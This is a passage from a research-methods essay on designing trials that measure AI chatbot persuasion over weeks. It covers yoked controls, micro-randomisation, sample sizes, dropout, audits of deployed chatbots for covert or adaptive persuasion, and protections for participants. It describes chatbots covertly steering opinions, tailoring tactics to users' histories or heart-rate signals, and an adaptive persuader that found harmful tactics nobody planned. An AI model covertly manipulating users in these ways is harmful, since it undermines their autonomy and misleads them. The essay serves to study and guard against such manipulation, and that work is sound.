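In this hypothetical case, half of the advantage comes from variety, which a persuader could achieve by choosing at random. Only a quarter comes from tailoring the sequence to the person.

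### Following someone else's sequence

A trial with a yoked control pairs participants and randomly assigns one of each pair to the adaptive system. The other gets the same treatment at the same points, regardless of their own responses. Variety, frequency and days without messages are therefore the same for both, so a difference in their outcomes should come from how well the sequence fits the person. Yoking would have equalised the number of texts in the trial with diabetes patients, where the algorithm sent more than the random method did.

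*Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* (Faber, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 62 medical students treated virtual patients in six scenarios of a computer game. After each scenario, the game gave or withdrew help, such as a longer checklist, according to how one student in each pair had played, and the other student got the same help. The two groups performed about equally well, but the method ran into an unexpected problem because the help chosen for one student also happened to suit the partner in 64.9% of scenarios.

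A persuasion trial could have the same problem if most people respond to the same few tactics. Suppose a well-fitting tactic adds 10 points and the yoked group gets one by accident 65% of the time. The adaptive group's advantage is then 3.5 points instead of 10, and a trial needs about eight times as many people to detect it. Faber and colleagues paired students with similar experience, which probably made accidental matches more common. A persuasion trial could instead pair people at random and record how often the yoked person got the tactic the algorithm would have chosen for them.

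Yoking is harder in a live conversation because replies written to one person don't make sense to another. If one person mentions a sick mother, a sympathetic reply about her would baffle the yoked partner. Researchers would have to copy each session's instruction, not its text. Both chatbots might be told to use a personal story on Tuesday and stay silent on Wednesday, while each wrote its own replies. A second model could check that the replies followed the instruction. The yoked partner's sessions would also have to run a day behind the first person's, and the researchers would need a rule for when the first person drops out.

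A trial could also vary only the information the chatbot receives about the user. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions, while a headset measured their heart rate and pupil size. The chatbot received these signals in half of the conversations. Before people knew the chatbot had this access, they rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals.

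Only the chatbot with the signals was also instructed to infer the user's state and choose a suitable tone, so those instructions could explain some of the advantage. To test this, researchers could give the chatbot a stranger's heart rate along with the same instructions. The conversation would still make sense because the chatbot would be replying to the user's own words. If the advantage remained, reading the user's own signals could not have caused it.

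### Finding the cause of a decline

If the fixed persuader becomes less persuasive, researchers also need to find out why. They could add several tests in the last two weeks, after measuring *D*, and randomly assign each person to only one, because a test may change how people respond afterwards. Feedback, however, would have to run from the start, with half the participants in each arm learning after every session whether the advice was right.

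| Test | If people have habituated | If they distrust the source | If they recognise the tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two weeks without sessions** | Effect partly returns | Effect stays low | Effect stays low unless they forget |
| **An unrelated, striking event before the usual persuader returns** | Effect returns for a while | Effect stays low | Effect stays low |
| **A new source using the old tactic** | Effect returns if the source seems different enough | Effect returns | Effect stays low |
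| **The old source on a new kind of topic** | Effect returns if the topic seems different enough | Effect stays low | Effect stays low |
| **No feedback on the advice** | Effect still declines | Decline shrinks or disappears | Effect still declines |

The break tests for spontaneous recovery. Some people in every arm, including the neutral one, would have to take it, since opinions may drift during two weeks without a chatbot. The striking event, which might be a lively group game, tests for dishabituation, so researchers must measure the response to the old persuader afterwards, not the response to the event itself. If the event works by raising general arousal, as the dual-process theory holds, it should also make people more responsive to an unfamiliar persuader. Researchers could check this with a separate group.

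Switching to a new source or topic tests how far the decline has generalised. Changing the source can't distinguish habituation from learned distrust, because the effect could return in either case, so the feedback test matters most there. The feedback test is imperfect too, because people can catch some errors without being given the answers, so researchers should include some questions that almost nobody can check.

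### Randomising every session

Researchers could measure the early and late effects by comparing separate groups, but a micro-randomised trial gets more information from each person. Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues proposed this design for health apps in *Micro-Randomized Trials* (2015) and illustrated it with *HeartSteps*. The app randomly decides whether to make a suggestion up to five times a day for 42 days, giving up to 210 random decisions per user. Researchers can then compare the same person with and without a suggestion, as well as different people with each other, so they need far fewer participants.

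In a chatbot trial, a coin toss before each session could decide whether the chatbot pursues a persuasive goal or just talks about the topic. The difference between the two kinds of session is the persuasive effect, and researchers can follow it from week to week. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, define such an effect at occasion *t* as

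effect(*t*) = E[*Y*(past, 1) − *Y*(past, 0)]

Here *Y* is the outcome soon after the session, 1 means the chatbot tries to persuade this time, and 0 means it doesn't. "Past" stands for everything the trial has already done to the person, and E is the average over people and their different pasts.

The effect therefore depends on the schedule. Qian and colleagues compare one prompt every other day with four prompts a day. People on the heavier schedule may be so tired of prompts that one more does nothing, while the same prompt works well on the lighter schedule. A micro-randomised trial measures the effect of one more attempt on the trial's own schedule, so the result may not hold for a chatbot that tries more or less often.

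The effects of earlier sessions can carry over into later ones. If Monday's argument still influences people on Tuesday, it should, on average, influence those who get a persuasive session that day about as much as those who don't. Comparing the two groups on Tuesday is therefore still fair, but it doesn't measure the total effect of six weeks of persuasion. For example, someone who takes a walk after one prompt may walk less later in the day, so adding up the effects of separate prompts could overstate their combined effect.

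Researchers can get both answers by combining the two kinds of randomisation. *BariFit*, an app for people who had undergone weight-loss surgery, assigned each user to one of two methods of setting step goals for 120 days, and randomised activity suggestions five times a day within both groups. A persuasion trial could assign each person to the adaptive or fixed system for the whole period, then randomise again before each session within each arm. Comparing the arms would show the effect of six weeks of a policy, and comparing sessions within each arm would show how the effect of a single attempt changes over that time.

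The method has several requirements:

- **Known chances.** The researchers must know the probability of a persuasive session on each occasion, and it must never be 0 or 1. An adaptive algorithm would therefore need a floor like the one Li and colleagues set.
- **Separate participants.** One person's sessions must not affect another's answers, which could happen if a couple both took part and compared notes.
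- **A consistent treatment.** A language model writes different text each time, so the trial estimates the effect of an instruction, averaged over all the texts it produces.
- **Attention to missed sessions.** The estimates cover only the sessions that people attended. In *HeartSteps*, people missed about one suggestion a day because their phones were in a bag or coat, and the team raised the number it sent.

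### Late starters, one-off users and holdouts

If an outside event during the trial, such as an election campaign that begins in week 5, makes everyone harder to persuade, a researcher who simply compares early and late sessions will mistake its effect for habituation. The event biases each system's measured decline, but it doesn't bias *D* as long as it affects both systems equally.

Software companies have the same problem when they test new features. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its news homepage with one for the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank quickly from day to day. Users had probably clicked expecting Outlook.com, then learned that the button had changed. Microsoft ended the test early.

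Researchers can separate the effect of repeated exposure from that of outside events by having one group start late. Suppose persuasion has an effect of 10 points in week 1. In week 6, its effect is 5 points on people who have faced it throughout and 8 points on people who face it for the first time. The campaign and other outside events then account for 2 points of the decline, and repeated exposure accounts for the other 3. Until week 6, the late starters should use the chatbot for neutral conversations, so that they are as familiar with it as the other group.

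Sadeghi and colleagues prefer a simpler method that doesn't need participants who start late. They calculate the difference between the treated and untreated groups in each period, then see how it changes. This method has more statistical power, but a season or event that changes the treatment's effect can distort the results. They also warn against plotting the effect by how many days a person has used the product, because people with the most days of use are probably the keenest users.

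Single-exposure groups also let researchers test whether weeks of conversation do anything that one conversation does not. Unlike the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a future trial could randomly assign participants to one session or thirty. Both groups should answer the final questions on the same day. A third group, given its single session near the end, would show how much the effect of an early single session had faded.

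The trial by Velez and colleagues included a similar comparison. One group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single persuasive conversation, which shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. But that conversation was openly persuasive, while the other group's persuasion was brief and covert, so comparing the groups doesn't show how a first attempt differs from a repeated one.

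A persistent holdout is a randomly chosen share of real users who go without a feature for months or years, like the 10% in the marketing trial who kept getting ordinary messages. Comparing them with other users shows the feature's total effect on people who use the product by choice. This is the best design for measuring slow effects, but it doesn't show how the feature produces them. A company that withheld memory from 2% of its chatbot's users could learn whether memory changed what people bought over a year, but not whether the change came from persuasion, better answers or more frequent use.

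### Auditing deployed systems

Trials measure how a chatbot's attempts at persuasion affect people. They don't show whether the chatbots people already use attempt to persuade them, or how often those chatbots have the opportunity. Velez and colleagues argue that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion, because it has to appear in a chatbot's output. An auditor could send the same questions every week and look for answers that begin to favour one side.

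Detecting adaptation would take more work, because an adaptive system might behave well with a new account. Auditors could create accounts with scripted histories, such as one in which the user always rejects statistics and another in which the user always rejects personal stories, and then ask the chatbot the same question from each account. With access to logs, they could also replay real users' opening messages with and without those users' histories. If the history changes which tactics the chatbot uses, it is adapting its persuasion to the person.

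In their own trial, Velez and colleagues replayed the first turns of pre-treatment conversations under the persuasive instructions to predict which participants would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted opportunities went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their opinions did not move further than the lowest third's.

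Researchers can also use logs to see how far a trial's conditions are from ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of Claude's conversations in the United States were about elections or voting, and only about 0.01% included a request for a recommendation on how to vote. A trial that pays people to discuss politics every day could therefore find a strong effect that few users would experience.

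Audits and logs cannot show that an attempt at persuasion worked. The system chooses which tactics to use on each person, so people who get a tactic more often differ from those who get it less. Researchers would still have to randomise the tactic's use to find out whether it changed people's minds.

### How many people

For a comparison between two arms, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*) / *δ*²

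Here *δ* is the smallest difference in change worth detecting, *σ* the standard deviation of the outcome, and *ρ* the correlation between a person's early and late answers. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size *δ*.

Suppose people rate their agreement on a 100-point scale, the ratings have a standard deviation of 25, and the correlation is 0.5. The term 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*) is then 625. The trial needs about 2,450 people per arm to detect a difference of 2 points, about 610 for the 4 points in the earlier example, and about 390 for 5 points.

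A trial with five arms of 2,450 people would need more than 12,000 participants, or about 15,300 if a fifth of them drop out, far more than in the trials so far. Velez and colleagues randomised 3,160 people to three arms. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 per arm, which they calculated would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, or 7.5 points on this scale. A five-arm trial to detect a 5-point difference would need nearly 2,500 people, allowing for the same dropout rate, and is feasible.

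Using new topics in each session could increase the number of participants needed, because someone's view of school uniforms is a poor predictor of their view of parking charges. If the correlation between sessions fell to 0.2, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 3,900 people per arm.

Having all the persuasive arms follow the same policy in week 1 reduces the required sample size. Their early effects should then be equal on average, so researchers can compare the late answers directly and use the early ones only to adjust for differences between people. This multiplies the required sample size by (1 + *ρ*)/2, which reduces 2,450 to about 1,840.

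Averaging over several sessions helps more. With five sessions in the first week and five in the last, and a correlation of 0.5 between any two sessions, the sample needed for 2 points falls from 2,450 to 490. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because sessions in the same week probably resemble each other more than sessions five weeks apart. Still, extra sessions with the same people are likely to be cheaper than recruiting thousands more.

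The sample size must also allow for tests of what causes a decline. If an arm of 2,450 people splits into five equal test groups, each has 490 people, enough to detect a difference of about 4.5 points between two groups. A small recovery after a break could easily go undetected. The same difficulty made it impractical to measure whether a second partisan article adds to the effect of the first.

### When people leave

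Dropout biases the results most when it depends on the treatment. Suppose that by week 6 the chatbot still shifts half the people in each arm by 10 points, but the other half have tired of it and shift by only 2. The average is 6 in both arms. If everyone stays with the adaptive system but 80% of the tired people leave the fixed one, the average among those who remain is still 6 in the adaptive arm but 8.7 in the fixed arm. Adaptation would then seem to have weakened persuasion, when its only effect was to keep tired people using the chatbot.

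Researchers can reduce this problem by paying people to answer the final questions even if they have stopped using the chatbot. They also have to decide how to count missed sessions. If they want to measure a system's total influence in ordinary use, they should count a missed session as one with no persuasion, because a chatbot can't persuade someone who isn't using it. But to learn whether people's responses have weakened, they have to make assumptions about how the person would have responded in that session.

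*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports two checks on whether its long-term results were affected by participants who did not return. Reweighting gives more weight to people who returned but resemble those who did not. Bounding estimates how far the result could change under unfavourable assumptions about those who did not return. AI kept its advantage over human persuaders in both checks.

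The most cautious bounds are very wide. If 10% of answers on a 100-point scale are missing, the average could fall anywhere in a 10-point range, from its value if all the missing people had answered 0 to its value if they had all answered 100. That range is much larger than a 2-point effect, so preventing dropout is better than correcting for it. Velez and colleagues got final answers from 81% of people in each arm, and Kirk and colleagues also found no difference in dropout between arms. Equal rates are reassuring, but the arms could still lose different kinds of people, so Velez and colleagues also checked that those who answered were similar in all arms.

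### Repeated questions and changing models

Asking people the same question every week can change their answers. They may repeat what they said last time to seem consistent, or think harder about a topic because they keep being asked about it. They may also guess what the trial is for. Velez and colleagues mixed their question about universal basic income with questions on other policies, which can make the purpose harder to guess. A trial could also question a random part of each arm only at the end. If their answers matched the final answers of the rest of their arm, the weekly questions probably made little difference.

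Participants can also change how they interpret a scale during a trial. Someone who called a chatbot "trustworthy" in week 1 because it seemed honest might call it that in week 6 because it rarely crashes. Carrillo and colleagues tested whether the items in their questionnaires kept the same statistical relationship to each other over four weeks. If the relationship changes, a rise in the average score may not reflect a rise in trust.

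The provider may also replace the chatbot's model during the trial, so that later sessions use a different persuader. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by running an open model whose weights they controlled. Researchers who want a leading commercial model should ask the provider to keep one version available and test it each week with the same prompts. They could also stagger the start dates, so that an update reaches some people in their second week and others in their sixth. This makes the effect of the update easier to separate from the effect of exposure.

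If an adaptive system learns from all its users during a trial, people who join late get a better-trained persuader than those who joined early. Researchers could avoid this by freezing what the system has learned about people in general before the trial starts, and then letting it learn only about each individual.

Researchers sometimes have to change a trial themselves while it is running. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had encountered the subject of basic income. Velez and colleagues therefore added an economics story to the daily news and suggested financial topics for conversation. They did this in every arm, which kept the comparison between arms fair. But in a trial of habituation, such a change would make the late weeks more intense than the early ones and could hide a decline in people's response.

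### Protecting participants

A trial of manipulation should not cause the harm it studies, so the most important choice is which opinions or decisions the chatbot tries to influence. Wei and colleagues used everyday opinions and avoided personal advice on health, money or safety. Trivia, invented products and a choice between two equally good charities would also work. Having the chatbot argue opposite sides with different participants also avoids pushing them all towards one opinion. Harmless topics make the results less realistic, since people may defend their savings more carefully than their opinion of an invented product.

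Participants cannot consent to a specific deception without learning what it is, but they can agree that they might be deceived. Velez and colleagues told people beforehand that they might encounter persuasive information. A trial with false claims should go further and say that some of the chatbot's statements may be wrong and that the researchers will explain why at the end. This notice is also a warning, and a general warning halved the persuasive effect in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. Giving every arm the same notice keeps the comparison fair, but the effects will probably be smaller than without it.

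Participants cannot forget a disclosure, so Wei and colleagues waited until halfway through their study to tell everyone about the sensors. People rated the chatbot less persuasive afterwards, and the advantage from the signals fell from 1.42 points to 0.33. Disclosure may have caused these changes, but so may the two earlier conversations with the same argumentative chatbot. A longer trial should disclose the purpose early to a random half of the participants and to the others only at the end.

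An adaptive persuader needs closer supervision than a fixed one, because it may find harmful tactics that nobody planned, as the chatbot trained on simulated users did. Researchers should give the system a list of permitted tactics and check its conversations every day. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that their chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions in all conditions before the main study.

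The team should set the stopping rules before the first session. It might withdraw a tactic after one serious complaint, and close an arm if its members' distress exceeds that of the neutral arm by a set amount. Someone outside the team should make these decisions, since the researchers have an interest in finishing. Participants also need a way to stop at once. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, every conversation had a button that let participants end it and alert the researchers, and participants used it only for technical problems.

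At the end of the trial, the researchers should tell each participant the chatbot's goal and correct every false claim it made to them. People who dropped out need this too. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed them, and also let participants have their data permanently removed.

Debriefing participants may not undo the influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral judgements, and the shift was still there two weeks later. Researchers should therefore measure opinions again some weeks after the debriefing. If people who talked to the persuader still differ from the neutral group, researchers should contact them again with the missing facts and the best arguments for the other side.
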